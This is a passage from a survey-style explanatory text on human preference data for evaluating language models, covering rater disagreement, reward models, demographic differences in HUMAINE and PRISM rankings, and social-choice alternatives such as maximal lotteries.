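Visitors to Arena write their own prompts, so usually only one person judges each pair of replies, and the votes can't show how often people disagree about the same pair. In HelpSteer2 and MultiPref, two datasets for training reward models, several people judged the same pair, but the developers originally published only the combined labels. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) released the individual judgments and used them to study why the raters disagreed.

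MultiPref has 10,461 pairs of replies to 5,323 prompts, according to *ResponseRank* (2025). Four people from a pool of 227 compared each pair, two of them ordinary crowdworkers and two with a graduate degree in the relevant subject. Each person either declared a tie or picked the better reply and said whether it was slightly or clearly better. HelpSteer2, from Nvidia, has about 12,000 pairs with three to five raters each. Its raters scored each reply separately from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, so Zhang and colleagues treated a one-point difference as a slight preference and a larger difference as a strong one.

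A pair counted as split if raters preferred different replies and at least one rater had a strong preference. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs were split, compared with 24% in HelpSteer2. Raters strongly preferred opposite replies in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs. Nvidia's original HelpSteer2 release left out the items with the most disagreement, so anyone who used it would have overestimated how often people agree.

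Rater error alone could produce percentages close to these, so they do not show how often people's tastes differ. Suppose everyone prefers the same reply in every pair, but each rater picks the wrong one 10% of the time. Four raters would still split on 34% of the pairs (1 − 0.9⁴ − 0.1⁴), and three raters on 27%. This calculation ignores ties and the rule about strong preferences.

### Ten causes of disagreement

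Zhang and colleagues read 100 pairs from each dataset on which raters had disagreed and sorted the likely causes into ten categories. Three of the researchers then labeled another 50 pairs from each dataset and agreed moderately well (kappa of 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2). A pair can have several causes, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

| Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
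|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | Asked to pretend to be a database server, one reply describes the server and the other starts acting as one. | 20% | 22% |
| Length | On whether gold or silver makes a better gift, one reply has 356 words and the other 53. | 38% | 44% |
| Format | One comparison of two kinds of hot pot is a numbered list, and the other uses headings. | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Both replies give a recipe for refried beans in the style of the poem "Jabberwocky". | 14% | 22% |
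| Complexity | One explanation of Schrödinger's cat brings in the Copenhagen interpretation, and the other is simpler. | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | On acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet, one reply says there are none and the other lists some. | 16% | 0% |
| Capability | One reply gives up on a garbled sum, and the other tries to interpret it. | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | One reply helps to design a video game about overthrowing the US government, and the other declines. | 5% | 4% |
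| Two kinds of refusal | Asked why Latinos are privileged, one reply makes a general remark about privilege and the other corrects the assumption. | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Asked for an algorithm from group theory, one reply offers a method for finding prime numbers. | 14% | 24% |

Length was the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. Raters prefer longer replies on average, but many want shorter ones. Arena's style control corrects only for the average voter's taste, so it cannot represent voters who want opposite things. Refusals caused more disagreement in MultiPref, which includes prompts written to provoke harmful replies.

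Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences rather than raters' mistakes. The table is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because they inferred the causes from the replies without asking the raters. They also didn't apply the categories to pairs on which raters agreed. Many of those pairs probably differ in length too, so finding a difference in length doesn't show that it caused the disagreement. An error in a reply is also ambiguous evidence, because one rater may have missed it, or both may have noticed it and disagreed about how much it mattered.

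### Reward models and model judges on split pairs

Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on HelpSteer2's combined scores. When raters agreed on the better reply, the model's scores for the two replies differed by an average of 1.57 points. When raters strongly preferred opposite replies, the average difference was 1.34 points, compared with 0.86 for pairs that most raters considered a tie. A chatbot trained on such scores would learn a preference that raters strongly disagree about almost as firmly as one they share.

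The researchers also tested whether reward models could distinguish pairs of responses that split raters from pairs that didn't. A useful model would show a smaller difference in scores for a pair on which raters were strongly split than for one on which they agreed. Ordinary reward models did so only 40% to 49% of the time, slightly worse than chance.

Zhang and colleagues therefore built a reward model that predicts an average score and a spread for each reply. The difference between two replies' scores then follows a bell curve. The area under the curve between −0.5 and 0.5 gives the predicted share of ties, and the areas on either side give the shares of raters who prefer each reply. Suppose the average difference is 0.5 in favor of reply A. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the model predicts that 50% prefer A, 48% see a tie and 2% prefer B. With a standard deviation of 2, it predicts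 that 50% prefer A, 19% see a tie and 31% prefer B. An ordinary reward model would treat these two cases alike.

This model predicted raters' choices about as accurately as the ordinary models, and it identified the split pair 62% of the time on MultiPref and 58% on HelpSteer2. A related model that predicts the distribution of scores from 1 to 5 reached 65% on HelpSteer2. These are improvements, but both models would still mislabel many individual pairs.

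A model judge that could declare a tie still named a winner in 73.8% of the MultiPref pairs on which raters split, about the same as the 73.1% for pairs on which they agreed. Naming a winner in a split pair isn't always wrong, because a three-to-one split still has a majority. But when one reply in a split pair complied with a request and the other refused, the judge chose the complying reply 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. When both replies refused, it favored those that suggested professional help over those that simply said they could not comply.

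To see whether this affects benchmarks, Zhang and colleagues looked for split items in WildBench, which uses a model judge to score replies to real users' requests. They read the 50 prompts that their model rated most divisive. In 21 of them, some chatbots complied and others refused, and the judge always preferred the ones that complied. Another eight prompts were underspecified. In six of those, one chatbot asked the user to clarify, and it lost in five of the six.

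The researchers recommend removing divisive items from benchmarks of general ability. In a benchmark of naturalness or emotional fit, this would remove much of what the evaluator wants to measure. Evaluators could instead keep the item and record what share of raters took each side, as Li and colleagues do. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) trains reward models on these shares from MultiPref, HelpSteer2 and a newer Nvidia dataset. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) points out that many open datasets don't allow this, because each rater judges a different set of replies. The newer Nvidia dataset, described in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), has three to five raters per pair and asks each for a short written reason, so researchers can compare the apparent cause of a split with the reasons raters gave.

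### The same rater on another day

Some disagreement arises because people change their minds or never had a firm view. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (October 2026) asked 87 people to compare pairs of replies to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, with one reply in each pair using stored information about them. Three days later, ten of them judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

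The ten raters preferred the same reply again in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). They repeated 34 of the 46 choices they had first called "much better" (73.9%) and 17 of the 29 they had first called "slightly better" (58.6%). Stronger preferences would plausibly last longer, but the sample is too small to establish this. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −7 to 37 percentage points, even before accounting for all the choices coming from the same ten people.

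This instability limits how often even a judge that knows each person's tastes can match their choices. Leaving ties aside, people would repeat 68% of their choices if they picked their usual favorite 80% of the time on every pair (0.8² + 0.2²). A perfect personal judge would then match 80% of their choices. People would also repeat 68% if they always made the same choice on 36% of the pairs and chose at random on the rest (0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5), but the judge would then match only 68%. The true ceiling is probably between 68% and 80%.

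Because slight preferences were unstable, the researchers tested their reward model only on strong ones. This gave them cleaner labels, but it makes the model's 72.8% accuracy a poor guide to how well it judges close calls. Many comparisons of two good voices or two kind messages are likely to be close.

Absolute ratings can be even less stable. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examines cases in which a person rated the same reply more than once. One person gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers think this rater had no real preference about a routine greeting but had to enter a number anyway. Another person gave scores of 87 and 54 to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. Unlike the first rater, this person seems to have had real considerations in mind, and may have seen the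 answer as balanced the first time and evasive the second.

Experts do not always repeat their own scores either. Lin and colleagues asked the experts who had scored business proposals to score some of them again about three months later. Only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, while 25% fell by one point and 37.5% rose by one. The study does not give the number of proposals, and these percentages could come from as few as eight scores. The experts could also have changed scores by one point and still ranked the proposals in the same order, so the result is stronger evidence that their scores changed than that their opinions did.

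Some of the experts' judgments were also harder to imitate than others. After being adjusted slightly for each expert, the language model matched about 36% of their scores for technical validity but only 4% for innovativeness. Lin and colleagues suggest that technical validity can be judged from the proposal, whereas innovativeness requires outside knowledge and values. This explanation doesn't fit well with the market size results, because judging market size also seems to require outside knowledge, yet the model matched 34% of those scores.

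### What raters read

Raters may also disagree because some have not read everything. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) had 300 people compare 1,000 pairs of replies, with three raters per pair. Raters had to move the mouse over blurred text to read it, which let the researchers record what they read and for how long.

Raters rarely skipped the beginning of a reply but often skipped words near the end. They skipped an average of 22 words in the reply they rejected and 16 in the one they chose, although the rejected replies were slightly shorter. This may be sensible, since a reader can often tell early that a reply is bad. But the method may encourage skipping, because some participants said the mouse slowed them down.

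Skipping text did not explain the disagreement. Raters who agreed had looked at 58% of the words, and those who disagreed had looked at 57%. Those who disagreed read slightly more slowly and went back and forth between the two replies more often. This suggests that they found the choice difficult, since careless readers would more likely have read fast.

When raters skip part of a reply, the answer key can be wrong even if they agree. If all three raters stop before the last paragraph, they will miss any mistake in it and may all choose the worse reply. Adding raters who read the same way would not help. De Langis and colleagues suggest asking comprehension questions about the end of each reply.

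### Differences of taste

MultiPref's raters also compared each pair on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) used these answers to find out where disagreements begin. They looked at judgments in which one reply was better on at least one quality and worse on none, so it should win however the rater weighted the three. Raters' overall choices contradicted their own answers in only 16 of 2,707 cases (0.6%). When the researchers replaced each rater's answers with the average of the other three raters' answers, the contradiction rate rose to 28.8%.

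The raters therefore disagreed about how helpful, truthful or harmless the replies were, not only about which quality mattered most. Their answers were very consistent, so few of them seem to have clicked at random. But some may have been consistent because they chose a favorite first and then marked it as better on everything.

People can also weigh the same qualities differently. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (November 2026), seven students of English or psychology compared 60 pairs of short stories by language models. For each pair, they chose the better story overall and on five qualities: authenticity, empathy, engagement, narrative complexity and how much emotion it provoked. On average, two readers made the same choice 54% of the time, barely more than chance.

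The researchers estimated how closely each reader's overall choices followed their choices on the five qualities. Two readers relied mostly on engagement and authenticity, while another two gave weight to most of the five. The readers' comments differed in similar ways. Some valued a clear story, and others valued an immediate emotional effect. The researchers describe these groups as exploratory because there were only seven readers.

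They also point to three pairs on which all seven readers agreed, as a sign that readers could recognize a clear difference. This is weak evidence, because about one pair in 60 would be unanimous if everyone chose at random. There is better evidence of real taste in one reader's choices, which favored the story by the newer, reasoning-trained model in 80% of the pairs. The stories appeared in random order, and random choices would rarely produce a figure above 63%. The most skeptical reader chose the newer model's stories 37% of the time, which could be chance. A model judge preferred them in 59 of the 60 pairs, so its choices showed no sign of the readers' differences.

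Raters' tastes may differ more on some questions than on others. In *Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation*, Jangra, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues (2025) had three people compare texts that a model had written with and without a sample of an author's style. Agreement was 0.779 on which text better covered the requested content, 0.641 on which was closer to the author's style, and 0.400 on which they would use in their own writing. The same raters produced the same order of agreement across the three questions a month later.

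These are raw agreement rates, and "both" was the most common answer to all three questions, so much of the agreement could be due to chance. The high figure for content may therefore mean that the raters could rarely tell the texts apart, rather than that they agreed on which was better.

### How to tell noise from taste

Asking the same people twice helps separate noise from taste, because people who choose at random disagree with themselves as often as with one another. Real raters may combine stable preferences with occasional slips. Suppose 60% of people prefer reply A, 40% prefer reply B, and everyone picks the reply they don't prefer 10% of the time. A would receive 58% of the votes (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1). People would repeat their own choices 82% of the time but agree with a random other person only 51% of the time.

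This test needs repeat ratings of the same reply by the same person, as well as individual judgments. Ghafouri and colleagues note that preference datasets rarely collect repeat ratings. Repeating a small set of items would be enough to estimate how consistent raters are, without doubling the cost of the benchmark.

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) shows how to include such items. Its raters judged how similar two replies were. They saw some pairs again after a long delay, with the order reversed so that a habit of favoring one side would not look like a stable opinion. Other pairs contained two identical replies, to check attention. Raters gave 46 of these 48 pairs the highest similarity score, but they repeated their exact ratings of ordinary pairs in only 16 to 19 of 24 cases, depending on the question. Raters can evidently pass an attention check and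 still give unreliable ratings.

Recruiting more raters per item reduces the random error in A's share but doesn't remove the real split. It doesn't correct the slips either, so even with a thousand raters the share would be near 58% instead of the true 60%. The designer can use the repeated items to estimate how often people slip, then adjust the share.

Pan and colleagues tested whether the past choices of 80 MultiPref raters predicted their later ones. They took up to four of each rater's earlier comparisons in which one reply was better on one quality and worse on another. If a rater chose a slightly more helpful reply over a slightly more truthful one, helpfulness must matter more to that person. The rater should then also choose a much more helpful reply over a slightly more truthful one. The researchers predicted a choice only when every set of weights on the qualities that fitted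 the earlier choices led to the same answer.

Pan and colleagues used each rater's earlier choices to predict later ones, and were right in 90 of the 106 later comparisons in which the rater had a favorite. This suggests that many raters make stable trade-offs. The researchers did not report whether another rater's earlier choices would have predicted the answers equally well, so the result does not show that the tastes were personal. No fixed set of weights fitted the earlier choices of two of the 80 raters.

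Removing unreliable raters carries risks. *RE-PO* (2025) estimates each MultiPref rater's reliability and gives less weight to those with low scores. It rated most raters as reliable, but like Arena's filter for arbitrary votes, it may penalize unusual tastes. Ghafouri and colleagues found that filtering can also change the answer key. In a dataset about harmful prompts, less consistent raters gave harm ratings that averaged 13 points lower on a 100-point scale. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the prompts, but the researchers did not show that the new verdicts were better.

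*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) filters individual judgments rather than raters. It removes logically inconsistent labels and keeps disagreements about how good a reply is, as long as the raters prefer the same reply. Under that rule, the splits in HelpSteer2 and MultiPref would not count as genuine disagreement, because those raters preferred different replies.

None of these checks can detect raters who are each consistent but interpret the question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one rater may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical. All three could repeat their choices perfectly, and their past choices would predict their later ones. Interviews with raters can reveal the problem, and a more precise question can reduce it. For the message to a grieving friend, the designer could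 ask which reply would make the friend feel understood and, separately, which would help the friend decide what to do. Raters may still disagree on both questions, and some of those differences may be related to age or background, a pattern HUMAINE was designed to measure.

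## HUMAINE's comparison of rankings across age and background

HUMAINE, from the research recruitment company Prolific, ranks AI models by the votes of people whose age, ethnicity and politics are known. Voters on Arena are anonymous, so its ranking can't show whether older and younger people prefer different models. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) describe HUMAINE's method and its results for 28 models, and conclude that a single leaderboard hides real differences between groups, especially age groups.

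### Recruiting and voting

Petrova and colleagues recruited the 23,404 participants from the US and the UK in 22 groups, or strata: three age bands and four ethnic groups in each country, plus three political affiliations in the US and five in the UK. Someone who belonged to several strata, such as a 25-year-old Hispanic Democrat, could take part once for each.

Participants chose their own topic and chatted with two unnamed models side by side for at least three turns. Half the conversations lasted six turns or more. Participants then chose the better model, or declared a tie, on five questions:

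| Question | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Task performance and reasoning | Doing the task and thinking soundly |
| Communication style | Language, tone, personality and level of detail |
| Interaction fluidity | Keeping the conversation flowing and adapting to the user |
| Trust, ethics and safety | Reliability, openness and ethical conduct |
| Overall winner | Everything together |

Users sent every message to both models at once. This kept the two conversations comparable, but it may have distorted users' judgments of fluidity. If one model asked what the user had in the fridge and the other suggested a recipe, the reply "eggs and spinach" would fit the first conversation but interrupt the second.

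### Separating age, ethnicity and politics

If a 21-year-old Democrat prefers model A, the reason could be age, politics or neither. Comparing this person with young Republicans and older Democrats helps to separate the two. HUMAINE's statistical model does this for all groups at once. It gives each AI model a baseline strength and a small bonus or penalty for each group:

A's advantage = (A's baseline − B's baseline) + (A's group adjustments − B's group adjustments) / √3

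The total group adjustment is the sum of the adjustments for the rater's age, ethnicity and politics. An extended version of the Bradley-Terry model then turns the advantage into probabilities of a win, a loss and a tie.

Small groups can produce large differences by chance, so the calculation shrinks the adjustments toward zero unless the votes show a consistent pattern. Prolific's announcement of the first results, *HUMAINE* (2025), compares this to a separate volume control for each of the three characteristics, with the votes determining how far each is turned up.

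The last step reweights the results to match the census. Suppose a model wins 60% of its comparisons among younger adults, 50% among the middle group and 40% among older adults. Its overall win rate would be 50% in a sample with equal numbers in each group, but 48.5% after reweighting to a population that is 25% younger, 35% middle and 40% older. HUMAINE applies the same principle to the adjustments instead of the win rates. Reweighting corrects only for the characteristics it includes, and HUMAINE's did not include education or gender. It also cannot correct for differences between people who sign up for paid online studies and others of the same age and background.

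The formula assumes that the effects of age, ethnicity and politics add up. Petrova and colleagues checked this using how often people in each combination of groups declared a tie. Adding the separate effects worked well for age and politics in the US, where combinations explained only 7% of the variation in tie rates. For politics and ethnicity in the UK, combinations explained 50%, but some had few observations, such as 26 for Black supporters of Reform UK. The check also covers only how often people chose a winner, not which model they chose.

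### How the rankings differed

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models. DeepSeek's V3 was second. Mistral's Magistral Medium and xAI's Grok 4 and Grok 3 followed, with scores too close to rank confidently.

A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places. The average was 1.5 places for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. For comparison, two completely unrelated rankings of 28 models would differ by about nine places on average. Magistral Medium is the paper's main example:

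| Magistral Medium's rank | Ages 18–34 | Ages 55 and over |
|---|---|---|
| US | 1st | 5th |
| UK | 2nd | 10th |

The model's largest gap in rank, from first to tenth, is between young Americans and older Britons, so it reflects country as well as age. From the youngest to the oldest participants, the model fell four places in the US and eight in the UK. Gemini ranked higher among older participants and came first among the oldest in both countries.

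Rankings also differed by metric. Grok 3 was second on task performance but eighth on both communication style and interaction fluidity. Magistral Medium was second on fluidity, seventh on task performance and twelfth on trust. DeepSeek's V3 was fifth on task performance and did better on communication style, though the paper is inconsistent about whether V3 or Gemini ranked first on style. Someone who wants a pleasant conversational partner could therefore choose a different model than someone who wants tasks done well.

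However, the separate questions are less independent than they look. Prolific derived them from a pilot in which 514 Americans rated models on 30 qualities and barely distinguished many of those qualities. In Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*, a follow-up with data on 51 models up to June 2026, a single factor explained 65% of the variation in the five answers. Participants seem to form one general impression that influences all their answers, so a model that solves the user's problem may also get credit for its tone. But in about 17% of the votes with an overall winner, at least one specific answer favored the other model.

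### Taste, topic or noise

As on Arena, small differences can move a model several places when its competitors are close. Each stratum had between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons, or roughly 130 to 190 per model. With 160 comparisons, the standard error of a win rate is about 4 percentage points, so two models whose true win rates differ by 4 points would appear in the wrong order about a quarter of the time. Overall ranks are steadier because each model had 1,400 to 2,300 comparisons in total, according to BGR's *These 7 AI Chatbots Are Better Than ChatGPT, According To Users*.

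The statistical model removes some of this noise by shrinking the adjustments. One of its parameters sets the typical size of the age adjustments and would show how much the age groups differ, but Petrova and colleagues do not publish the estimate or its uncertainty. Without them, readers can't tell whether the 2.8-place movement in ranks reflects a gap of two percentage points in win rates or ten. The model starts by assuming that a typical adjustment changes the result against an equal opponent by about two points, which could be worth several places in the crowded middle of the table.

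Two findings still suggest that some of the age difference is real. The strata were of broadly similar size, so noise alone should have moved ranks about as much for politics and ethnicity as for age. That comparison is imperfect, though, because the calculation may have shrunk the politics and ethnicity adjustments more. Magistral Medium also did worse among older people in both countries, which were separate samples.

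Even if the difference between age groups is real, it may reflect the topics they discussed rather than their tastes. Participants chose their own topics, and older people may have asked about things that Magistral Medium handled badly. Giving everyone the same prompts would test this. An easier check would be to compare age groups within each topic, using the topic labels that Petrova and colleagues produced with GPT-4.1.

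Prolific's accounts differ in emphasis. In its 2025 announcement, Prolific said group differences were not large enough to "fundamentally alter the top-level rankings". The paper, based on about 12% more comparisons, calls a single leaderboard "insufficient". All three authors work for Prolific, which benefits commercially if evaluators decide they need carefully recruited participants. This is a reason to want the missing estimates, but it isn't evidence that the results are wrong. Prolific has also published evidence that demographics are weak predictors of how individuals judge, and it released the votes, which other researchers have used to test a different voting rule.

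### What a tie means

Participants declared a tie in 65% of verdicts on trust, ethics and safety, but in only 10% on the overall winner. The 2025 announcement suggested two explanations: the models may be about equally trustworthy, or the question may not have applied to many of the conversations. The second is plausible because GPT-4.1 classed 71.5% of the conversations as information seeking, and asking about football results, for example, gives a participant little basis for comparing the ethics of two models.

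HUMAINE cannot separate these explanations because participants could only choose model A, model B or a tie. A "not applicable" option would have helped, as would conversations designed to raise an ethical problem, which Petrova and colleagues recommend for future tests.

Participants found communication style much easier to judge than task performance. They declared ties on 17–20% of communication style verdicts, whatever their age, while ties on task performance rose from 32% among the youngest group to 39% among the oldest. But a low tie rate doesn't mean people agree, since they may firmly prefer different models.

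Ties also depend on the prompt and the person. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) found that ties in arena-style votes were 37% more likely on very easy questions and 35% more likely on highly objective ones. In HUMAINE, people under 35 declared a tie on the overall winner 9.7% of the time, compared with 12.5% for those 55 and over. Prolific's follow-up found that a participant's earlier votes helped predict whether they would declare a tie, so some people are more willing than others to pick a winner.

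Frequent ties make a ranking easier to change because they bring the models' scores closer together. Suppose people who choose a winner prefer model A to model B by two to one, and a tie counts as half a win. A scores 65% if 10% of comparisons are ties, but only 56% if 65% are ties, so less noise could change its rank.

VentureBeat reported that trust scores in HUMAINE had "surged from 16% to 69%" between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. The figures measure how often each model ranked first on trust across demographic groups, not the share of people who trusted it. They can mislead because a model can rank first in most groups by a narrow margin, even if most participants see no difference.

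### Evidence from other countries

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) covers far more countries than HUMAINE but has far fewer participants. The researchers recruited 1,500 English speakers from 75 countries, also through Prolific. Participants wrote their own prompts, rated replies from up to four models on a sliding scale and continued the conversation with their favorite. The researchers encouraged them to discuss their values and controversial subjects, where disagreement was likely.

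PRISM's rankings varied by region. Mistral 7B was seven places higher in Africa than in the overall ranking, a small Llama model was seven places lower in Asia, and Google's PaLM 2 was four places lower in the US. These shifts are larger than HUMAINE's average shifts, but they are the largest in PRISM, and noise may explain much of them. The US and UK samples included about 600 participants, which left around 900 for the rest of the world. When the researchers drew random samples of 100 people from the whole dataset, the leading models often changed places.

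Rankings also depended on the topic. Zephyr 7B did well on controversial subjects and poorly when people could talk about anything, while Claude 2 did the opposite. Older participants were more likely than younger ones to discuss elections and travel, so if a comparison of age groups ignores topic, an effect of topic can look like an effect of age.

PRISM also shows why an evaluator might recruit a broad sample even if background predicts little about any one person. Kirk and colleagues simulated panels of 100 people choosing one model for everybody. An all-white panel's choice suited the US population as a whole slightly better than a representative panel's choice did, but it suited non-white participants less well. No choice suited everyone, since even the most popular model in the US sample was people's favorite only 45% of the time when it appeared alongside three others.

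Before building Meta's *Community Alignment* dataset, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, 2025) surveyed nationally representative samples totalling 15,000 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For everyday prompts, such as a request for help talking to one's mother, participants chose between a standard reply from a Llama model and three replies written to reflect different values, such as traditional or secular ones. Preferences varied widely within every country, but the overall pattern was similar in all five.

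That finding leaves out every case in which someone chose the standard reply, and how often people chose it varied by country. Americans chose it 61% of the time and Indians 35%. The difference might reflect culture or translation quality. Either way, the survey is better evidence of variety within countries than of similarity between them.

The survey also points to a limit of HUMAINE, which is that people can only choose between the replies they are shown. Someone who has lost a parent might want a message that draws on their faith, but their vote won't show this preference if both models offer secular comfort. The 21 models that Zhang, Milli and colleagues tested tended to express the same values. When the researchers took four replies from one model, on average only 15% of the sets included one with traditional values. Asking one model for four replies that "represent diverse values"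 raised the figure to 60%. The researchers used this method to collect the *Community Alignment* dataset, which contains 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people.

### Predicting one person's choice

Knowing someone's age or background does little to predict which reply they will prefer. In its follow-up, Prolific predicted votes from features of the conversations with about 66% accuracy, and adding information about the person barely helped. Prolific also reports that demographics explain about 1% of how people judge, but this figure covers things like how much they write in their comments and whether they weigh one quality or several, and doesn't directly measure which model they choose.

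Groups can differ visibly in their preferences even when group membership only weakly predicts an individual's vote. Suppose 53% of younger people and 47% of older people prefer model A to a typical rival. Guessing from age would be right only 53% of the time, and age would explain less than 0.4% of the variation in votes. But if neighboring models on the leaderboard are one point apart, the 6-point gap could separate A's ranks in the two groups by about six places. Prolific found shifts of this kind between countries. DeepSeek's models ranked three to four places higher in the US than in the UK, while Claude Opus models ranked higher in the UK by a similar margin.

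A person's past judgments usually predict their other judgments better than their background does. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) found this when predicting how individuals would perceive text. The advantage can be small, though. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), a model judge given eight of a person's own judgments correctly predicted that person's verdicts on helpfulness 52.5% of the time, compared with 48.3% when given someone else's.

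Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, trained a reward model with one part shared by everyone and another part specific to each person. On 200 people from *Community Alignment*, the shared part was right about 67% of the time, and adding the personal part changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Results on PRISM were similar. The method detected strong artificial preferences that the researchers planted in the data, but it may have missed weaker or more complicated ones. Movva and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, improved predictions on *Community Alignment* by learning how much weight each person gave to particular features of a reply. Personal preferences may be easier to detect when they are tied to features that people recognize.

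These studies predicted votes that people had already cast. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead invited 530 PRISM participants back after two years to talk to models trained on their earlier ratings. Each person compared four unnamed models: a standard one, one given a written description of the user, one trained on everybody's ratings and one trained to adapt to that person's ratings. Participants preferred both trained models to the other two, but the personalised one did only slightly better than the one trained on everybody's ratings. The written descriptions made little difference, even when they included a summary of the person's preferences as well as demographic facts. Some participants' tastes may have changed in two years, and many had given few ratings to learn from, so a model with more recent data might have adapted better.

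## Robust lotteries as an alternative to a single ranking

HUMAINE can show that younger and older people rank models differently, but an evaluator making one recommendation for everyone must still combine their votes. Leaderboards usually do this with the Bradley-Terry model. Social choice theory, the study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision, offers other methods. In *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose replacing the ranking with a lottery, which assigns each model a probability. They choose the probabilities so that no group of users does too badly.

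### Cycles, overlooked winners and copies

Suppose three people each rank three comforting messages from best to worst. The first ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. These majority preferences form a cycle, so no single ranking fits them all. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out that this can happen even when every rater is consistent, as these three are. The Bradley-Terry model would give the messages equal scores and predict that each has a 50% chance of winning any comparison, although the raters split two to one on every pair.

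Cycles seem to play only a small part in Arena's votes. Under the Bradley-Terry model, A's lead over B plus B's lead over C must equal A's lead over C. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) measured how far 15,001 Arena votes on 32 models depart from this rule. The departures accounted for 4.2% of the variation in the models' leads, versus an average of 2.5% in simulated votes that followed the rule apart from random noise. The simulations rarely exceeded 3.5%, so the excess is probably real, but leads can break the rule without forming a cycle. Combining votes on different kinds of prompts could also produce the excess.

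A cycle matters less if it lies below the top of the ranking. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) found that GPT-4 beat every other model in a selection of early Arena votes, although the models as a group did not fit a consistent order.

Bradley-Terry may not rank a model first even when voters prefer it to each of the others. In an example from Xing, voters choose model A over model B 60% of the time, A over model C 60% of the time, and B over C 88% of the time. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) shows that Bradley-Terry ranks models by their average win rates when every pair has the same number of votes. A averages 60%, while B averages 64% (the mean of 40% and 88%). The fitted scores put B about 21 points ahead of A on Arena's scale and predict that B would win 53% of their comparisons, although voters prefer A.

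Whether A or B deserves first place depends on what the ranking is for. Someone choosing between A and B should choose A, but B does better against a randomly chosen rival. Xing also suggests distrusting the averages, because B's advantage over C might be obvious while A's advantages are larger but harder to notice. A close vote can mean that two replies are about equally good or that raters missed an important difference, and it is impossible to tell which from the votes alone.

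Because the fitted order follows average win rates, adding copies of a model can change the order of the others. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time and C 70% of the time, while B beats C 85% of the time. A's average is 65% and B's is 62.5%, so A ranks first. If C's developer submits an identical copy, A's average becomes (60 + 70 + 70) / 3, or 67%, and B's becomes (40 + 85 + 85) / 3, or 70%. B now ranks first, even though A still beats B 60% of the time.

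Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, tested this on a public set of over 100,000 Arena votes. For each model, they looked for the rival whose copies would help it most, then added ten copies of that rival. Most models gained between one and seven places, and one rose from 19th to 4th. Copies can also distort predicted win rates without changing the ranking. In an example from Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, one model beats another 90% of the time, but adding copies of a third model lowers its predicted win rate to 63%.

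Copies also give a developer more chances at a lucky score, as in the test where Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) simulated this in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, using Arena's published scores, and found that a single copy raised some models seven or more places. The gains were larger in categories with fewer votes per pair.

Hays and colleagues propose a remedy that keeps the single ranking. Each developer ranks its own models in advance, and the site then lowers the score of any model that outscores one its developer ranked higher. A developer with two copies would have to choose which to rank higher before seeing the votes. More votes would also reduce this effect of chance, but they would not stop copies of C from changing the order of A and B.

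The same problem can affect reward models. Procaccia and colleagues trained one on descriptions of Paris, using a language model to simulate raters who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. When they added near-copies of some descriptions, the topic with the highest average reward changed from romance to art. They designed the example to show that this can happen, so it does not measure how common the problem is. They address the problem by giving a reply less weight if the dataset contains similar ones.

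### Margins and the maximal lottery

Khalaf and colleagues start from the votes on each pair of models and do not fit a score. The margin of model i over model j is

M(i, j) = (votes for i − votes for j) / (votes for i + votes for j)

If 80 of 100 voters prefer model 1 to model 2, model 1's margin over model 2 is (80 − 20) / 100 = 0.6, and model 2's margin over model 1 is −0.6. The majority-margin matrix is a table of all these margins, with one row and one column per model. Halving a margin and adding 0.5 gives the win rate, so a margin of 0.6 means a win rate of 80%.

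A maximal lottery is a set of probabilities, p₁, p₂ and so on, that satisfies the following condition for every rival j:

p₁ × M(1, j) + p₂ × M(2, j) + … ≥ 0

A model drawn at random from the maximal lottery wins at least half the time on average against any rival. In rock-paper-scissors, the maximal lottery gives each move a probability of one third. In *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015) trace the idea to Germain Kreweras in 1965 and, independently, Peter Fishburn in 1984.

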